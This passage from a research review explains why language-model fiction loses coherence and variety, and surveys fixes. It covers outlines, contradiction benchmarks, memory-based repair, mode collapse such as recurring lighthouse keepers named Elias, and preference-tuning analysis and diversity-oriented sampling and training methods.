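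The outline also keeps related events close together in the text while the model is making up the plot. Ten points of 20 words each come to 200 words, so the letter and its consequence are never more than 200 words apart. The finished story then takes its long-range structure from the outline, much as the English translation of *Les Misérables* takes its structure from the French original.

A story drafted from an outline inherits the outline's faults. If the outline has a lonely woman find a letter and forgive her father, better sampling at the drafting stage will vary the sentences but not the plot. Fan and colleagues saw this problem in their first step, where the generated premises were fairly generic and many began with "the man", whereas people's premises often named particular fictional worlds. Their judges compared two stories at a time, so the 67% preference doesn't measure how similar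 the premises were.

Models may also favour style over events when they plan. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models a list of 200 possible constraints on a story, 50 each on style, events, character and setting, and asked them to choose 20. The models chose style constraints 1.78 times as often as event constraints, or about seven of the 20 compared with four. When the instructions emphasised creativity, the models chose event constraints 19% less often and character constraints 29% less often, in favour of setting. This gives some reason to doubt that asking for a more creative plan will produce more plot, although choosing constraints isn't the same as writing an outline.

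Fixing generic plots therefore requires changing the outline itself. Eldan and Li did something similar for TinyStories when they made every story include three random words.

### Counting contradictions

An outline can't hold everything. Whatever it omits, such as the colour of the seal, stays as far away as before. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, built a benchmark for the contradictions that result. Its 2,000 prompts ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A language model then extracts passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs and quotes the evidence for each contradiction. The score for a story with e errors and w words is

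$$\text{errors per 10,000 words}=\frac{e}{w/10{,}000}$$

averaged over all of a system's stories. The table includes ordinary models, two models trained for long output (LongWriter-Zero and Suri-I-ORPO), and two systems that write in several steps. SuperWriter reflects on its drafts and revises them, while DOME combines a changing outline with a memory.

| System | Average words | Errors per 10,000 words | Errors per story |
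|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| SuperWriter | 6,036 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| DOME | 8,399 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| Suri-I-ORPO | 4,279 | 2.45 | 0.60 |

Training for length did work for LongWriter-Zero, which wrote long stories with an error rate not far above Qwen3-32B's. Avoiding loops is a separate ability from keeping facts straight, since Suri-I-ORPO had the highest error rate here even though only 3% of its outputs in the earlier test had a heavily repeated 10-gram.

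The true error rates are probably higher, because the checker misses many errors. When Li, Guo and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, it found 55% of them, and about 12% of the errors it reported were false alarms. Two professional web novelists found only 17%, but they read all 200 stories in two days, at a dollar a story, and may have read too fast. Their result is therefore weak evidence that many contradictions don't trouble readers.

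Most errors concerned facts and time. The contradicted fact typically appeared 15–30% of the way through a story and the contradiction at 40–60%. The average gap between the two was 31% of the story for errors of geography, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story, but only 5% for slips in narrative perspective. The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length. In two Qwen models, entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole, so a system could use it to decide where to check.

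### Memory and repair

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, describe a system that does this checking while it writes. It keeps one memory for things that should never change, such as the rules of the world and the characters' attributes, and another for events, relationships and unresolved threads. For each scene, it works as follows:

1. It retrieves the parts of both memories that matter for the scene.
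2. It lists what must be true before the scene, what the scene must change and what must not happen. For Ilse, the letter must be sealed beforehand, she must know afterwards that her father is alive, and he must not appear in person.
3. The model drafts the scene.
4. The system checks the draft against the list and the memories, with more effort where the text seems uncertain.
5. If it finds a violation, the model rewrites only the sentences at fault, up to a set number of attempts.
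6. Only a scene that passes enters the memory.

The second step would also catch some semantic repetition. Although the passage about Ilse contradicts nothing, it would fail this step because she never learns what the letter says. This works only if the plan requires something to change in every scene.

Li, Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 prompts from the contradiction benchmark. The table gives errors per 10,000 words for stories with a target length of 3,000 words. "Direct" means the model wrote the story without help.

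| Model | Direct | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.31 | – | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

These apparently large improvements rest on very few errors. One error in a story of w words adds 10,000/w to that story's score, so the averages for each task show roughly how many errors there were. Qwen3.5-Plus apparently made one error in 20 stories without help and one with ConWriter. The second added less to the score because it was in a longer story, of about 14,000 words. GPT-5 went from two errors to one. Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved clearly, from perhaps ten errors to one. DOME helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash a little but made Qwen3.5-Plus worse, so an outline and a memory can introduce contradictions as well as prevent them.

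### How much help strong models still need

Strong models need little help to avoid contradictions in stories of a few thousand words. GPT-5 averaged one detected error per 11 or so stories of 9,000 words each. If the checker misses natural errors as often as planted ones, the true rate is about one error per seven stories. GPT-5 did better than any multi-step system in the benchmark, but those systems ran on other models, so the comparison doesn't show how the same aids would affect GPT-5.

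At the same rates, a 90,000-word novel by GPT-5 would contain about one detected contradiction, and one by Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly five, but neither benchmark test included text close to that length. The tests also leave out the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

There is less evidence on whether strong models can keep a story moving without a plan. A contradiction score can't settle the question, because a story in which nothing happens has little to contradict. The falling grades in Roush and colleagues' test of long fiction can't settle it either, because the models may have had to write past a natural ending. A better test would give the same strong model the same premises with and without an outline, and count the scenes that change something in the story.

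## Why different models tell similar stories

An outline can keep a single story moving, but the next story may have the same outline. Ilse's story could change something in every scene and still share its letter, absent father and reconciliation with most of the model's other stories. Penalties on repeated tokens don't help, because they count only the tokens in the current text.

Researchers call it "mode collapse" when a model mostly gives a few of the many acceptable answers. In fiction, the model can reuse the same plots, names and phrases.

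### Counting echoes of a plot

In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the first part of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station, and collected 100 continuations. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells the man to give it up and turns away. Nothing similar happens in any of the continuations. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18. A bakery appears as a landmark in 16.

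To measure such echoes in other stories, they developed the Sui Generis score:

1. They divide a story into segments of 30 or 50 words.
2. They cut the story after segment j and have a model write 20 new continuations from there. They do this for every possible cut.
3. GPT-4 checks whether each continuation contains an event similar to the one in segment i, ignoring names and other details. The share that do is the echo rate, p_ij.
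4. They average the negative logarithms of the echo rates, giving more weight to early cuts:

$$SG_i=\frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^j\log p_{ij}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^j}$$

With λ = 0.9, an event that the model produces from the opening alone lowers the score more than one it produces only when given most of the story. Suppose the third segment's event appears in 10 of 20 continuations from the first cut and 16 of 20 from the second. The negative logarithms of these proportions are 0.69 and 0.22, and the score is 0.47.

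An event that appears in no continuation would have an infinite score. The highest published scores are 13.82, the negative natural logarithm of one in a million, so the echo rate was presumably given a floor of one in a million. An event echoed in just one of 20 continuations scores only 3.0. A story's average score therefore depends mostly on how many of its events never appear in the model's continuations.

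Xu, Jojic and colleagues compared human texts with stories that GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B wrote from the same prompts. Half of the 100 prompts came from the Reddit forum that Fan and colleagues used, and half from Wikipedia summaries of television episodes. The human texts scored much higher in every comparison. Llama's stories scored only 0.6 to 1.6 points higher when GPT-4 rather than Llama wrote the alternative continuations, while the human texts scored more than 6 points above Llama's. The two models therefore share many of their plot events.

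GPT-4 was fairly reliable at judging whether two events matched. On 20 pairs, its judgements had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the average of four human judges, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity and 0.33 for self-BLEU. The score also had a correlation of 0.55 with ratings of how surprising each segment was, which suggests some connection with what readers notice.

The comparison with people is lopsided, however, because the method compares every story with continuations written by a model. A human story can score high just because people write differently from models, so the result doesn't show how much people's stories resemble each other.

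### Two stories for the same prompt

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) avoided this problem by also comparing human stories with each other. They chose 44 prompts from the same Reddit forum, each with two human stories of 200 to 300 words. The two writers posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither was likely to have copied the other's ideas. Ten models then wrote two stories for each prompt.

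Each test used three stories written for the same prompt, a reference and two candidates, to determine which candidate's narrative was closer to the reference. For the main set of 53,240 tests, GPT-5 described each story's themes, actions and outcomes, and software compared the embeddings of these descriptions. On 100 tests, this method agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (86%).

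When the reference and one of the two candidates came from the same model, that candidate was judged closer to the reference between 80% and 90% of the time for most of the models, compared with 50% for a random choice. The figure was 74% for Kimi K2.5 and 63% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that had only had instruction tuning. For human writers it was 30.8%, so a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's.

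This can happen if models write something like an average story. If human stories were points scattered around a circle, and the models' stories were bunched at its centre, two random human stories would be farther from each other than from the centre two-thirds of the time. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret their results similarly, suggesting that the largest commercial models converge on a "mean" narrative.

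Stories by different models also resembled each other, so the similarity isn't only because a model's two stories have the same author while the two human stories don't. When a model had written the reference story, a human candidate was chosen as the more similar one only 9% to 17% of the time. When people judged, they chose a story by a different model over a human one in 91% of judgements.

Thennal D K and Hatzel also tried two common remedies and judged the results with a small trained model. They showed each model all the earlier stories for a prompt and told it to write something as different as possible. Each model's stories became less alike but remained much closer to other models' stories than to human ones. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 helped only the OLMo model that had just instruction tuning, whose figure fell from 99% to 77%. It had little effect on the OLMo versions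 with preference training, and changing p in top-p sampling had no consistent effect on any of them.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories by sending five versions of the request "Write a story" 1,000 times each to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words for names, jobs and places. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51%, "keeper" in 48% and "Elias" in 27%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

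The obvious explanation is that the models imitate common stories. To test this, Hamilton and Mimno counted the same words in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and in OLMo 3's public training data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Novels | Fiction in web text | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
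| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in the novels. The names are more common in the post-training data, but still far too rare to explain how often the models use them. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in that data contain any of the 11 words, so a model that reproduced these proportions would use one of the words in about 4% of its stories. Even if it imitated only the stories from the reinforcement learning stage, where the words are most common, the share would be 11%.

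So training must greatly amplify something that is rare in the data, or the models must associate these words with this particular request. Most stories in the post-training data come from real conversations with chatbots, and many are fan fiction, so the users probably asked for something specific. Stories written in response to just "Write a story" might contain far more lighthouses, but Hamilton and Mimno didn't count those stories separately. They also had training data for only one of the four models.

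Hamilton and Mimno suggest that post-training makes models more likely to write the "safest" stories. Much of the fiction in OLMo's data features copyrighted characters or adult material, while a story about a lonely lighthouse keeper is inoffensive. Consistent with this idea, the share of stories with one of the 11 words rises from 3.0% in the instruction-tuning data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. But the idea remains a conjecture, which they leave to later work.

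### Stock phrases and unused vocabulary

A model that always writes about lighthouses may still be able to write about other things. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) looked for evidence of this in 1.1 million poems by 16 open models, covering 15 forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush".

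Yet the models had large vocabularies. Each rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words, even when Matthews and Hamilton counted only rhymes at most two lines apart. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published poems. That collection has only 1,442 poems, so the comparison is rough. Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy because they rarely use most of their vocabularies.

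The habits also differed between model families. Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Models share some stock material, but they haven't all converged on one style.

In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose that stories come out alike because models don't understand the roles events play in a plot. They adapted a classic scheme for folktales to Chinese web novels, defining 34 plot functions such as a prohibition, its violation and the exposure of an enemy. The best of seven models identified the functions in human-written passages with only 36% accuracy. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because the test covered only ten functions, and a writer can use a plot device well without knowing its technical name. The poems suggest instead that models can produce more variety than they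 usually do, at least in their wording.

### How preference tuning concentrates probability

After instruction tuning, developers usually train a model on preferences. People or other models compare answers to the same prompt, and the comparisons determine a reward for each answer. Training then raises the probability of answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write the goal as maximising

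$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the model before this training and π is the model after it. KL measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

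The factor on the right grows exponentially, so when β is small, a slight advantage in reward can make one answer dominate.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the rewards themselves favour familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and what is easy to process. If raters do this too, the reward includes a bonus for text that the earlier model found probable:

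$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+q(x,y)$$

where q(x, y) is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the solution gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Among equally good answers, training raises each answer's original probability to a power greater than 1. This is like lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers rather than to each token.

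In the invented example below, a model can write only three stories, and β is 0.1. In the first four columns of numbers, all three stories are equally good.

| Story | Before training | No bias | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | No bias, ferrymen rated 0.3 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keeper finds a letter | 50% | 50% | 78% | 95% | 10% |
| A beekeeper stands trial | 30% | 30% | 17% | 4% | 6% |
| Two ferrymen feud | 20% | 20% | 5% | 0.4% | 83% |

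If there is no bias and no difference in quality, training changes nothing. A bias of α = 0.2 gives an exponent of 3, and α = 0.5 gives an exponent of 6. Two stories drawn at random would have the same plot 38% of the time before training, 64% after training with the weaker bias, and 91% after training with the stronger one.

The last column shows that the reward can make a rare story dominant even without a preference for familiar text. In the lighthouse example, a preference for familiar text can make Elias the usual hero only if he was already the most likely one before preference tuning, because raising probabilities to a power doesn't change their order. If he wasn't, his stories must have earned a higher reward for some other reason, perhaps because they are so safe.

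### Evidence for and against this account

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset. Raters had judged the two answers in each pair equally correct and had also scored their overall helpfulness. Answers to which a base model (one without post-training) assigned higher probability tended to get higher helpfulness scores. The estimated α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

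The bias seems real, but it's harder to say how much collapse it causes. When two answers are equally correct, raters may prefer the clearer one, which may also be more probable. Raters who prefer familiar phrasing may not prefer familiar plots. Zhang and colleagues also used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, the bonus shrinks as the answer gets longer. With β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 would then give an exponent of only about 1.02 for a 300-token story, far too small to explain the sameness.

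Thennal D K and Hatzel's comparison of OLMo versions is better evidence that preference tuning matters, because the versions are stages in the training of one model. The version with only instruction tuning wrote the most varied stories, and it was the only one whose stories became noticeably more varied at a higher temperature. But its stories were still usually closer to other models' stories than to people's, so preference tuning can't be the whole cause.

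The conversation format may contribute. Chat software wraps each message in a template with markers for who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues report in *The Price of Format* that these markers alone make a model's stories more alike, even at high temperatures.

However, Thennal D K and Hatzel cite a 2025 paper by Padmakumar and colleagues in which post-training raised the novelty of models' writing above the average person's. Novelty here means difference from existing writing, and a model's outputs can all have it while closely resembling each other. A thousand stories about Elias and his lighthouse could all seem new, because such stories are rare in novels and on the web.

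That doesn't explain the results of Shypula and colleagues, also from 2025, who measured diversity of meaning and likewise found that post-training increased it. The choice of baseline may partly explain this finding. Thennal D K and Hatzel left OLMo's base model out of their comparison because it couldn't write coherent stories, and a study that counts only usable text would rate such a model as less diverse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that some models are more varied than the human text they should match, depending on the dataset, and that fine-tuning on examples can correct either too much or too little variety. Mode collapse is therefore a common but not inevitable result of post-training.

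### Asking for several answers at once

A model that has collapsed keeps giving the same answer to the same request. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask for five stories instead, each with a probability. The user may add that every probability should be below 0.10. The most likely reply is then a varied set, because five identical stories would be a poor answer. The method needs no access to the model's internal probabilities.

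In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from a direct request. It recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, and larger models gained more. The models tested included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, which are no longer current.

Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling probably comes from writing the answers together, so that each new one can differ from those already in the context, rather than from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for a list, on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when given the plain request and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, asking for probabilities raised coverage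 slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%. Zhang and colleagues found an advantage over plain lists in creative writing, so the probabilities may help there.

### Removing overused words and names

Another approach is to find a model's stock phrases and suppress them. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Gemma-3-12B with human text. The name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often in the model's writing as in the human text. The sequence "heart", "hammered", "ribs", ignoring common words in between, appeared 1,192 times as often.

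Their sampler lets the model write normally and checks the text against a list of such patterns. When a whole pattern appears, it goes back to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}\cdot10^{-10s}$$

where s is a strength between 0 and 1. At s = 0.2, the sampler divides the probability by 100. If the user asks for an essay about tapestries, "tapestry" can still be so much more likely than any alternative that it gets through. Simply banning first tokens is much cruder. For example, a ban on "catatonic" can also remove every other word that starts with the token "cat".

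The sampler removed all the listed patterns, and a GPT-5 judge rated the writing slightly higher, but backtracking slowed generation by 69% to 96%. Paech and colleagues therefore also trained the model itself to avoid the patterns, using Final Token Preference Optimization, which Liquid AI later applied to loops. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, this training lowers the score of "Elara" and raises the scores of "Nadia", "Freya" and other plausible names. It removed 83% to 92% of the patterns and kept quality within 1% of the original. Ordinary preference training on the same pairs removed 80% to 82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points out of 100.

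Suppressing a name doesn't guarantee variety, because the model may settle on another. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested this with 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. They measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name:

$$SR=\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

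where name i occurs c_i times among N characters. They split this chance into matches on names the model already overused and matches on other names. The last column of the table gives the share of characters in English stories whose first names appear in a US register.

| Method | Matches on overused names | Matches on other names | Names in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
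| Ban on the 20 commonest names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Reviewer that asks for new names | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Candidate names with a running count | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

The ban nearly eliminated the names the models had overused, but other names became common in their place, many of them invented. Gemma used "Hemlock" 44 times. Llama 3.3, which seldom names its characters, did so under the ban and called 78 of them "Zorvath". In an Antislop-trained version of Gemma, new names also became common as the listed ones disappeared. Merely telling the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help, and 13 of the 20 got slightly worse.

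The method in the last row has the model write the story with placeholders, then propose five sets of names with probabilities. Software rejects a set if any name in it already belongs to at least 2% of characters, either in the model's ordinary stories or in the current run. The proposals alone cut the overall chance of a match by 89%, and rejecting common names brought the reduction to 95%. The process uses 3.3 times as many tokens as writing a story directly. In a small blind test, readers had no clear preference between these stories and ordinary ones in names or creativity.

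Software can easily replace a name without changing anything else in the story, so better names don't produce better plots. The main tests gave each model five pictures or words to include in its story. Without these, the stories were more alike under every naming method, with an average embedding similarity of 0.31 instead of 0.27.

### Training for variety

A more ambitious remedy is to reward unusual stories during post-training. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, did this by changing direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred story y^w and a rejected story y^l, their loss is

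$$-\,\delta^w\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y^l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right)$$

Everything after δ^w is the ordinary DPO loss, which falls as the model comes to favour the preferred story. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The new factor, δ^w, is the preferred story's average distance from the other stories for the same prompt. A good story with a δ^w of 0.8 counts four times as much as one with a δ^w of 0.2, so the model learns more from good stories that are unlike the rest.

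The training data came from the same Reddit forum and used readers' votes as the measure of quality. After training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote stories about as diverse as the human ones, and their quality stayed close to that of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports a 23% gain in diversity and a 5% loss of quality. Given a prompt that ends "You're king now", GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while the retrained Llama also wrote about bear princes and a kingdom under the sea.

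Quality fell when the training data had too few stories per prompt, but using only high-quality examples fixed this. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) suggests that the training set can be small, reporting more varied wording and meaning from only 3,000 preference pairs, chosen so that the model wouldn't learn to write shorter answers. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, instead make diversity of meaning part of the training goal, alongside quality.

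These methods train a model to increase the distance between its outputs, and their evaluations measure much the same thing, so a model could score well even if its plots still follow a common pattern. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper, found that stories from a model trained to preserve diversity still concentrated on a few emotional arcs and a few types of opening.

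Selecting for unusual plots directly is possible but takes a lot of computation. Xu, Jojic and colleagues had GPT-4 write a story one segment at a time, proposing 100 versions of each segment and keeping the one with the highest Sui Generis score. The story scored 5.3 points higher than one written in a single pass, but took about 2,000 times as many calls to the model. On a stricter version of the score, with 100 continuations at each cut instead of 20, it still scored 6.4 points below the human story for the same prompt.

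None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. The most capable models in the plot comparisons were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The test of naming methods used stories generated between May and July 2026, mostly by small or inexpensive models. Mozo Quesada and colleagues could compare versions with and without reasoning in four model families, and reasoning didn't make the names more varied.
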